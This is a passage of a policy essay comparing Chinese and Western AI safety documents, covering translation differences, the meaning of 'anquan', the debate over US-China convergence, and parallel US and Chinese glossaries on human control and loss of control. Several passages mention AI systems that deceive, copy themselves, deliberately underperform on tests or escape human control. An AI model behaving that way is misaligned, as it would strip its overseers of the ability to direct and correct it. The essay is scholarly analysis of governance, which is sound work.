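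None of these differences tones down an ambition for foreign readers, whereas that was the main pattern in Mokry's documents. A technical committee may have less reason than a foreign ministry to soften its wording. Headings are also a poor place to look for softening, because many of the substantive differences Mokry found were details that the English left out of the body of a text.

Larger changes appear in English press accounts of the framework, which probably have more readers than the official file. The Chinese preface states that AI has *already* shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves recursively. The summary printed with Thorbecke's Korea Times column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), describes the framework as warning only that AI "may show" such a trend. In Mokry's terms this is a difference in degree, and it matters for judging how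 seriously Chinese regulators take recursive self-improvement. It is unclear whether the writer of the summary worked from the Chinese or the English.

Another example is an interview about version 3.0 that the law professor Wen Yuheng gave to Chinese state television. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) contains English excerpts, and 华侨网, an overseas Chinese news site, reposted a fuller Chinese text as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the Chinese text, the interviewer says the framework sets out prohibited acts and draws red lines for people who download and use open-source models. The English version keeps the general point about managing open-source safety but omits the prohibitions and red lines. It also omits Wen's remark that companies must first meet the guidelines themselves. Wen's statement that innovation without safety would do more damage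 appears in English as "could become a potentially destructive force".

All three changes make the English milder, as one would expect from Mokry's results. But they come from a single interview, and an editor trying only to save space might have made the same cuts.

### Machine translation as a check

A reader who knows no Chinese can roughly reproduce Mokry's comparison by machine-translating the Chinese text and comparing the result with the official English. Mokry tested this with Google Translate and DeepL. Both translations showed every difference in degree that she had found by hand. Google Translate showed 94.7 percent of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4 percent. Only one substantive difference appeared in neither translation. The 2019 policy paper calls China "a country that suffered abuse and humiliation in the past" in English, but the Chinese version calls it a great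 power (大国). The Chinese term literally means "big country", which may be why neither translation showed the difference.

Mokry already knew where the differences were when she obtained these high scores. Her test measured how often a program's translation reflected a difference that an expert had found, but not how often it would raise a false alarm. Two English translations of the same speech differ in nearly every sentence, mostly for reasons of style. A reader who doesn't know Chinese would have to guess which few differences mattered, so their success rate is likely to be well below 97 percent. The method is still useful for finding omissions, because such a reader could notice if, for example, a paragraph about the balance of power appeared in the machine translation but not in the official English.

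For the AI framework, a program would probably catch the added "ensuring" and show that "secondary" and "derivative" translate the same Chinese word. It would help less with *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a news item from a civil society project on digital policy, still has the words "ChatGPT said" at the top, evidently left over from pasting in a chatbot's answer. The item calls the document the "AI Security Governance Framework", although the official English title has "Safety". A reader comparing the two might wrongly suspect that one of them is a mistranslation. Human writers are no more consistent. China Daily (2025) used both words in a single article about version 2.0 and its risks.

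Mokry tested dedicated translation programs as they were around 2022. Today's chatbots are more flexible, since a reader can give one both versions and ask it to list and explain the differences. But they may also tend to repeat the official English, a weakness her test couldn't reveal. China has spent years establishing fixed English versions of its political phrases, and these probably appear many times in a language model's training data. If asked to translate the Chinese phrase from the congress report, a chatbot might well produce the official "build a community with a shared future", because that is how the phrase usually appears in English. The comparison would then show no difference. Asking for a word-for-word version as well should reduce this risk.

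### Why correct words can still mislead

Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse* describes how China standardises the English versions of its official phrases. In 2014 a state publishing body and two translation organisations started China Keywords, a database of approved translations. A second database, covering foreign affairs vocabulary, followed in late 2018, and some of its entries are whole sentences. Translation officials regard keeping to the approved literal version as a sign of professional and political loyalty, which leaves translators little room to add explanations.

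Official English translations can be accurate and still puzzle foreign readers. Xi used a saying about blacksmiths, roughly "to forge iron, you must be strong yourself", when talking about fighting corruption inside the Party. The approved English is "it takes good iron to make good products", which a foreign reader could easily take for a remark about manufacturing. At the 2021 talks with American officials in Alaska, a Chinese interpreter used the approved phrase "a moderately prosperous society in all respects". Every word matches the Chinese, but an American couldn't tell from the phrase that the Party had pursued this as an official goal for decades.

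The AI framework has phrases like this too. Its Chinese preface promises to seek the right answers to AI's four "questions of the times", but doesn't list them. Any decent program can translate that sentence, but the reader still won't know what the questions are. The principles begin with a commitment to common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable *anquan*. Xi has used this formula for international security since 2014, and it is part of his Global Security Initiative. An official in Beijing would see that it ties a technical document to Xi's foreign policy, a connection a foreign engineer would miss.

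The framework's principles end by calling for AI to always remain under human control, which is close to the wording of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework states that it carries out that initiative, but a translation of the sentence alone doesn't show the connection.

Familiar English words can mislead readers more subtly. In China Daily's article on version 2.0, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory describes the framework as guarding the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. In Chinese political writing, the phrase means a limit that nobody may cross, whereas in English business usage it means profit or whatever matters most. Version 3.0 uses some of its strongest verbs with this phrase, telling regulators to strictly hold and solidly build the *anquan* bottom line. "Bottom line" is a correct translation for a program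 to produce, but the reader may miss that it marks a prohibition.

A set phrase sometimes implies an obligation. Bell (2022) warns that a vague line about "core interests" in a joint statement may look to the Chinese side like a commitment to do specific things, and that China may later change what those things are. Readers can also find too much meaning in a phrase. Bell notes that a startlingly vivid image in a translated statement is often just an idiom translated literally. A reader who has learned to look for hidden meanings in Chinese documents could mistake a figure of speech for a threat.

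Experts who understand every word of an official text can still disagree about how much a phrase matters. In November 2026 an article in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the term (智能爆发) more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and a better translation of the term wouldn't settle that disagreement.

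## Whether Chinese and Western documents mean the same thing by "AI safety"

Analysts disagree about what Chinese officials and companies mean by AI *anquan*. Some believe the term increasingly covers the dangers that worry Western safety researchers, such as AI that helps people build weapons or escapes human control. Others believe it still refers mainly to keeping chatbots within the Party's limits on speech. Both groups can cite official texts, sometimes the same one, to support their reading.

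### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders met for the Third Plenum, which sets out economic and social policy about once every five years. In the official English version of their decision, they call on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Safety is the goal of the oversight in the official version, while in Sheehan's, AI safety is a field that officials regulate, much like food safety. "Regulation" also suggests binding rules more than "oversight" does. But both versions translate *anquan* as "safety", so comparing them doesn't show whether the leaders meant safety or security.

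Sheehan interprets the clause by its position in the decision. It appears in a section on national security risks, in a part on public security that also covers disaster relief. It follows passages on food and drug safety, early warning of biological hazards, and cybersecurity. From this context he infers that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean chatbot content, because the decision deals with that elsewhere.

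The clause's position in the list is good evidence of how large a danger the leaders had in mind, but weaker evidence of what kind. Hackers using AI to shut down a power grid would fit the list as well as an AI system acting on its own, and the clause comes immediately after cybersecurity. The Party's own explanations didn't make the kind of danger clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology". Sheehan concluded that the evidence was mixed.

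Later documents support Sheehan's inference about scale. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI *anquan* incidents near earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for AI risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, read the plan much as Sheehan reads the plenum decision. But they translate the item as "artificial intelligence security", so people who agree about the danger may still use different English words for it.

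### The case for convergence

Sheehan argues more broadly that worries about extreme risks spread from Chinese scientists to the Party leadership. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that if AI systems repeatedly improved themselves without enough countermeasures, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". In 2023 two other influential Chinese academics, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, joined Western colleagues in urging big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at that year's summit in Britain.

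Sheehan doesn't treat the signature as proof, because the declaration imposed no new duties and Chinese officials had another reason to sign, the fear of being left out of international rule-making. He wrote in August 2024 that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be a stronger sign. China launched one six months later. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment but see "substantial domestic challenges" ahead.

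By then, 17 Chinese companies had made promises of their own. In December 2024 they signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a voluntary pledge in six parts. They promised to put someone in charge of AI safety and security, test models before release, protect data, look for weaknesses in their infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of newer systems such as AI agents and robots. The English text uses "safety and security" six times, which avoids choosing one word for *anquan*. It also lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of the company's Chinese name, so a reader searching the signatories for DeepSeek wouldn't find it.

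*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the pledge with the commitments that leading Western developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both include red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), openness about a model's limits, and an internal structure for managing risk. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Chinese drafters probably based the pledge on the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer that had signed in Seoul, so the pledge added 16 companies to those that had made similar promises.

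Singer also suggests that the companies made a separate pledge, rather than joining the existing one, because China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before it accepts the international version. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, came out two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. A voluntary pledge can also lead to binding rules. The alliance behind the companies' pledge works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

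Singer acknowledges that the two sets of promises differ. The Seoul signatories agreed to define levels of danger that a model must not cross and to plan what they would do if one did. The closest equivalent in the Chinese pledge is a promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines", with nothing about what happens when a model falls short. The Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open-source models. It doesn't mention weapons, and it touches on loss of control only in a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The pledge therefore resembles the Seoul commitments much more in its procedures than in the dangers it covers.

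English readers may also get different impressions of the pledge from different translations. Zhang and colleagues quote the signatories as promising "alignment checks", a phrase that would sound familiar to Western safety researchers. It does not appear in the English text held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, so they may have worked from another version. They also report that a July 2025 update to the alliance's pledge added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and that five new signatories joined after the update. They think the promise could refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is vague enough to cover many other things.

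Jack Clark wrote in the title of *Import AI 422* (Clark 2025) that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". He was referring to Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of about 20 Chinese and Western models, not to the pledge. The laboratory tested whether the models could do things such as carry out cyberattacks, give dangerous biological advice and copy themselves to other machines. Clark saw almost a one-to-one match with the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on when they release models. In the text, he concludes more narrowly that researchers in the two countries partly agree on what to study.

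Many Chinese companies test whether their models follow Party doctrine, but Clark also noticed that this study did not. Even when two laboratories use the same name for a risk, they can measure different things. Clark had doubts about two of the experiments, including one that was supposed to detect models that deliberately underperform. He thought it mostly measured how well they follow instructions.

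### Colville's objection

Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, considers this convergence imagined. His main evidence is China's national chatbot standard of 2025. Its appendix groups the 31 risks under five headings, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Developers are to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 and update them at least once a month. The figures in CSET's translation show how the minimum numbers divide up:

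| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Errors in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

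Developers can distribute the other 870 questions as they like. Political content comes first on the list, but discrimination has a larger minimum number of questions. The first group also isn't entirely political, since it includes pornography and the promotion of violence as well as subversion and separatism. The standard's keyword lists fit Colville's reading better. Developers need at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group but only 100 for each kind of discrimination, and there is no minimum for the other three groups.

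The engineers who wrote the standard may have taken the order of the groups from China's 2023 regulation on generative AI. Zhang and colleagues summarise the duties in that regulation in the same order, also starting with core socialist values. If the engineers did copy it, the order is weak evidence of their own priorities, but it is still evidence of the government's.

Colville found sample questions that illustrate the political part. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write them, and they were on sale as a supplement. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".

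Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories helped to draft the standard, and work on it was well under way before they signed. From this, Colville infers that the standard is a fair guide to what the companies meant by "AI safety and security" in the pledge. He adds that two of the scientists involved had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

Some of his details need correcting. He dates the standard to March 2025 and credits it to the Cyberspace Administration, but two other agencies issued it on 25 April. The question bank is in an appendix marked "for Reference", and the standard as a whole is recommended rather than mandatory. Even so, few developers are likely to ignore it, because a company can't legally launch a public chatbot in China without registering it with the Cyberspace Administration and passing an assessment.

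Colville also tested three chatbots: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. He asked each, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and gave stock assurances that the Chinese government protects the traditions of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's work in the region. When he asked Zhipu's model about the democratisation of Taiwan, it replied that there was no such thing.

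The test is very small, with three models and only one question that all of them answered. Colville reports no repeat runs, although chatbots often answer the same question differently, and no comparison with a Western model. The answers are what one would expect from companies that follow the standard, but they show only that these models filter political content, which Clark and Sheehan already accepted about Chinese AI. They don't show whether the companies also check if a model will help someone make a weapon.

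### What each side can answer

Believers in convergence can reply that a government may care about both political content and catastrophes, and may even put both in one document. The February 2024 forerunner of the 2025 standard did this. Like the 2025 standard, it lists 31 risks, but in CSET's translation it also tells companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Zhipu helped draft that document and signed the Seoul commitments three months later.

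Colville could answer that the two concerns never had equal weight. Under the 2024 document, whether a model passed depended on how many of its sampled outputs contained one of the 31 listed risks, while companies only had to "pay close attention" to the long-term dangers. A later draft dropped the mention of chemical and biological weapons, and the list of 31 risks in the final standard doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

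The committee that drafted the standard covers both dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, but the framework isn't binding. Zhang and colleagues, who want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, think the current rules mainly address harmful content and security problems. Colville therefore seems right about what Chinese companies must test for before they launch a chatbot, but Sheehan and Singer have better evidence about what Chinese scientists and officials say they fear. If China required companies to test whether their models help with weapons, and set a pass mark like the one for political content, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence than another declaration.

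Colville's argument is weakest where it uses the standard to interpret the pledge. A large company can send one team to help write rules on content and have another negotiate a pledge on testing, and the pledge has no item on political content. But a Chinese company might omit such an item because the law already requires it. The two scientists he mentions could be evidence either that Party priorities shape the work of everyone in the field or that people who worry about catastrophes also sit on standards committees.

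The companies' actions would be better evidence than the documents they sign, but little about those actions is public. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over a year, according to a Concordia figure in an opinion column that Jewish World Review reposted. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but didn't publish the results. If that report is true, an outsider who judged DeepSeek by its publications would underestimate its concern about these risks.

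Part of the disagreement is not about translation. Colville cites Benjamin Hilton, a Western writer on AI safety, whose list of catastrophic AI risks includes AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion. If that belongs on the list, China's content tests are not just an addition to what Western laboratories test for, because they help bring about something that some Western researchers consider a catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer could accept this and still argue that the two countries share an interest in preventing an AI-assisted epidemic.

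The place of political content in Chinese AI policy may also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as competing aims whose balance shifts with how China sees its economy and technological position. The two countries may not need the same definition of AI safety to make AI less dangerous. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026 argues that whether they agree to do the same things matters far less than whether each gets better at building AI safely.

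### Comparing many documents at once

A small selection of documents can make the two countries look either alike or different, so some researchers have compared larger collections. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by senior scientists, officials and company leaders. They searched for Chinese statements using the Chinese terms for "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", among others. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated those that had no English version.

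Wasil and Durgin found experts in both countries worrying about self-improving AI and about systems that escape human control. Only the Chinese statements dealt with content that breaks the Party's limits on speech, a difference that anticipates Colville's objection. Their quotations for both points include passages from the February 2024 requirements. They say that they did not try to be systematic, and they looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their collection therefore shows that such statements exist in both countries, but not that they are typical of either.

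For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and sorted passages into categories of risk and of governance, using a scheme adapted from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This gave them 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations.

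Two authors then separately rated how much the countries agreed in each category, and resolved any disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI itself to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
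| Moderate | Systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The documents overlap most on risks concerning whether products work properly and whether users know what they are getting. Help with weapons and loss of control, the risks that matter most in the dispute over convergence, fall under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap is only moderate. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but American documents discussed it much more.

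Even when China and the US both mention chemical weapons, they may be worried about different things. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, included hazardous chemicals in a set of model tests, but under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. It later changed the label to refer to "bottom lines" and "red lines". In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden instead asked how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet. This difference could affect test results. A model that refuses to give a recipe for a nerve agent would pass a test of forbidden content, but it might still make the agent much easier to produce by answering innocent-looking questions about laboratory technique.

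The study also gives some support to each side on red-teaming. Colville treats the standard's question bank as an example of the red-teaming that the pledge promises, which would make red-teaming largely a matter of content. But Siddiqui and colleagues also cite a 2023 Chinese machine learning standard that calls for simulated attacks, which an American security engineer would readily recognise as red-teaming. The simulated attackers range from those who can only see a model's answers to those who fully control its internal workings.

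These ratings depend heavily on which documents the researchers had. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, especially Biden's since-rescinded order. Companies supplied 115 of the Chinese quotations but only 22 of the American ones. So the study largely compares Chinese companies and agencies with one American administration. The researchers didn't calculate how often their coders agreed. None of their eight risk categories is political content, so the study hardly tests Colville's main point. It also isn't fully independent of the translation projects, since Siddiqui helped compile the China x AI reading list and Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI is a co-author.

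### A separate Chinese word for security

Western usage has been changing as well. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute when it was just over 15 months old, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration also avoids the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". A Chinese reader who depends on translations could easily miss this shift, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

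Zhao's May 2026 paper on *anquan* opens with the British example and proposes that Chinese engineers adopt *anbao* (安保) for security. "AI safety" would then remain *rengong zhineng anquan*, and "AI security" would become *rengong zhineng anbao*.

Zhao's main reason is that a distinction without a stable word gets lost in everyday work. Engineers can explain in conversation which kind of *anquan* they mean, but that explanation doesn't carry over into paper titles, database fields or safety review checklists. Zhao draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how categories, once built into an organisation's routines, affect what its members notice and record. Some ideas also become almost impossible to express, such as the safety engineers' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". It means that an attacker can undo the protections against accidents, but with one word for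 both, it becomes "if it isn't *anquan*, it isn't *anquan*", which loses that meaning.

Chinese has words for particular kinds of security, such as information security and cybersecurity, but Zhao argues that even together these don't cover the general concept. They leave out guarding a building, for example, or checking suppliers. *Anbao* could cover all of these, and it already has this sense in diplomacy. For instance, the Chinese embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police run a joint *anbao* mechanism to protect Chinese staff and projects. Zhao also considered *anfang* (安防), but Chinese speakers associate it with burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

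Zhao answers three objections. The most serious is that the existing names are too well established to change, since *anquan* appears in the titles of laws, standards and university courses. Zhao would therefore begin with new papers, textbooks and glossaries, where writers could give the official name and add the new term in brackets. Zhao also sees the old usage as a reason to start soon, because the longer one word covers both meanings, the more forms and databases will contain the ambiguity.

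Zhao answers the complaint that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term by saying that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" didn't either. The remaining objection is that safety and security are too intertwined to separate, since an attack can cause an accident. Zhao compares this to medicine, where causes, symptoms and treatments are closely connected but doctors still need a word for each. To study how an attack leads to an accident, engineers first need separate names for the two.

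The proposal would help translators of future engineering papers if enough Chinese authors adopt it, though Zhao expects it to take years to tell whether the word has caught on. The proposal would do less to resolve the dispute between Colville and the believers in convergence, because they disagree mostly about political content, which Zhao doesn't treat as a separate sense of *anquan*. A chatbot that denies the Party's account of Taiwan might count as a safety problem under Zhao's definitions because the system is affecting its surroundings, while a Chinese official might call it a security problem because it threatens the state.

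## Glossaries written side by side by American and Chinese experts

Experts can also write down what each side means by its own terms, without changing either vocabulary. A group of American and Chinese specialists in AI and national security has done this since 2024 in two parallel glossaries. The glossaries came out of a Track 2 dialogue (unofficial meetings between experts from two countries) that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) began in October 2019.

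### How a joint glossary became two

The idea for the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS came up in July 2019, around a session on AI governance at a forum that Tsinghua hosted. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, recalled in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that people from Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries could hold talks on AI and national security. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said they were worried about an arms race in which each country built up military AI without knowing what the other intended. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

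The participants published nothing about the meetings for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped them trust each other. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole considered these especially useful, because a country that thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to skimp on its own safeguards. But the experts kept finding words that the two sides used differently. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, said the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other's views.

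The American and Chinese experts at first planned a single glossary. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), a working group on terminology met in September 2023, went through 25 entries that appeared in both sides' proposals, and agreed to release a "joint glossary". The following April, Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reported that Tsinghua had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, with 25 "achieving joint interpretation".

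In February 2024 the teams met in Munich and discussed their first six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". Brookings described the work differently from Tsinghua. Its *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the two governments' first official AI talks that May, explains that the teams did not want a "lowest common denominator" definition. They compared definitions their own governments' agencies had already published. Tsinghua's "joint interpretation" could mean that the experts agreed on 25 definitions or only that they understood each other's, but the lists they later published give separate definitions.

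Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the working group, values the comparison for what it shows about each side's fears. "It's about understanding why we define things differently," Dong said in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily article (Xu, 2025). In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What Is the Biggest Risk of AI?"), Dong also writes that whoever gets their own definition of AI risk accepted as scientific consensus gains a form of power. If that is right, a single definition would usually require one side to concede. There is also a practical argument for separate lists, since unofficial experts can't change how their governments use a word, and a definition they agreed on might mislead readers about what the governments mean.

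Summaries can blur the difference between a joint glossary and two parallel ones. Xu calls the result a "shared glossary" that provides a common framework, and Xiao still spoke of a "joint glossary" at the webinar in January 2025. Either phrase could easily lead people to think that the experts had agreed on what the words mean.

The two sides published their first lists, on weapons and military command, in August 2024. They then turned to terms about AI risk. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American definitions came out on 15 March and the Chinese ones a week later. On 20 January 2026 both sides published a definition of one more term, "loss of control".

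### Whose definitions they are

The American list, which Brookings (2024) hosts and updates, quotes government publications, mostly Pentagon documents, where the experts thought it appropriate. It includes the caveat that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative". The first Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), draws on the Chinese military's dictionary, a military encyclopaedia, national standards and textbooks.

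Neither glossary has official standing, but the experts who wrote them are close to people with official standing. The 14 members of the Chinese working group include two professors at the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. An earlier list of the Chinese dialogue team's members ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

Some Chinese entries begin with a note that Chinese has no exact counterpart for the term. Others cover the same content as the American entry but add a condition.

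| Term | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | A time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact counterpart; the nearest idea is the decision a commander makes after receiving orders and working out what the superior intends |
| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | How clearly people can understand a system's workings, as long as this doesn't harm national interests |
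| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | Humans can direct, supervise, suspend or stop the system, and bear final responsibility for it |

The entry on transparency is probably the most important of these for diplomats. Under the Chinese definition, a government could withhold information on grounds of national interest and still call its system transparent. The American government keeps secrets too, but the American experts left secrecy out of their definition.

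An entry can also mislead when read on its own. In the Chinese entry on "meaningful human control", a human confirms the target. A few pages later, the Chinese entries on identifying and confirming targets describe what "the AI system" does, which includes confirming that a target is lawful. The American entries on targeting come from general military doctrine and don't mention AI. An American who read only the targeting entries might conclude that the Chinese experts would leave legal judgements to a machine.

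### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The American list takes its definition from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, published by a Washington think tank. Under that definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Finally, the weapon's design and testing and the operators' training must give them effective control of the weapon.

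The Chinese list describes this as "not an official military term" but a concept that scholars developed. The working group understands it to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as during target verification and just before the strike, and that the weapon doesn't act on its sensors or software alone.

The American definition of meaningful human control is mostly about what the operator knows, and the Chinese one is mostly about when the operator steps in. If an officer sends a well-tested drone to search an empty stretch of desert for a certain type of radar and destroy any it finds, this might satisfy the American definition, provided the officer knew enough at launch. It would fail the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the target before the strike. If an officer instead has two seconds to approve a strike and sees only a red dot on a screen, the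 Chinese definition, taken literally, is satisfied because a human has confirmed the target, but the American one is not. The Chinese experts would presumably object to this case too, because their separate entry on controllability requires that humans can supervise and intervene effectively.

The remark about official terms doesn't necessarily mean that the Chinese military rejects human control, though an American might read it that way. The phrase isn't the Pentagon's standard either. The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the American list quotes under another heading, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Chinese government also has official language on human control, which the Chinese list quotes in its entries on which autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

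### Catastrophic risk

The American list defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, even if only temporarily. It defines existential risk by the same percentages, applied to the whole world.

A footnote credits the figures to *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith about American defence planning in the 1960s. Pentagon planners at the time wanted to be able to retaliate by destroying a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which they considered enough to deter a nuclear attack. The glossary doesn't explain why a measure of nuclear retaliation is suitable for AI.

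It gives some odd results. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed ten million Americans would fall far short of the population threshold, since 20 percent of the country's roughly 340 million people is 68 million. A cyberattack that shut down half of the country's infrastructure for a day could qualify without killing anyone. The definition of existential risk would also surprise many Western AI safety researchers, who normally use the term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. An American security expert and an American safety researcher could therefore misunderstand each other even in English.

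The American thresholds are a poor guide to what Chinese experts would call catastrophic. Tsinghua CISS announced its own nine definitions in a notice that does not include their wording. Its August 2024 list and its later entry on loss of control do not measure harm by the share of people or infrastructure affected. China's national emergency plan lists AI incidents near earthquakes, which suggests that officials are thinking of much smaller events. Even the worst earthquakes in Chinese history killed far less than a fifth of the population. If a Chinese official warned of an AI disaster on the scale of an earthquake, an American using the Brookings list would not call it catastrophic.

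### Loss of control

The American entry on loss of control is a single sentence. It describes a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The causes it mentions are misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) and a capacity for deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

The Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is several pages long in both languages. It was written by Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute in Beijing. Li finds no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing and so builds one, starting from the ordinary meaning of "control". Li then draws on version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that a system might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for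 control. Li concludes that humans lose control if either the system doesn't operate according to the goals they intended or they can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

The second situation is close to the American definition, but the first is much broader. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent starts ordering from a supplier it was told to avoid, and an employee notices and switches it off. This is a loss of control under Li's definition, because the agent departed from its intended goals. It is not one under the American definition, where misalignment is only a possible cause and people lose control only when they can no longer direct or oversee the system. Two governments using these definitions could therefore count very different numbers of loss-of-control incidents.

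Li then describes two kinds of loss of control. In "behavioural loss of control", an AI agent leaves its intended path, with unpredictable physical consequences. The other kind concerns nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Quoting Framework 2.0 again, Li explains that training data includes basic theory about such weapons. If nobody manages this data effectively, extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn how to design, make and use the weapons.

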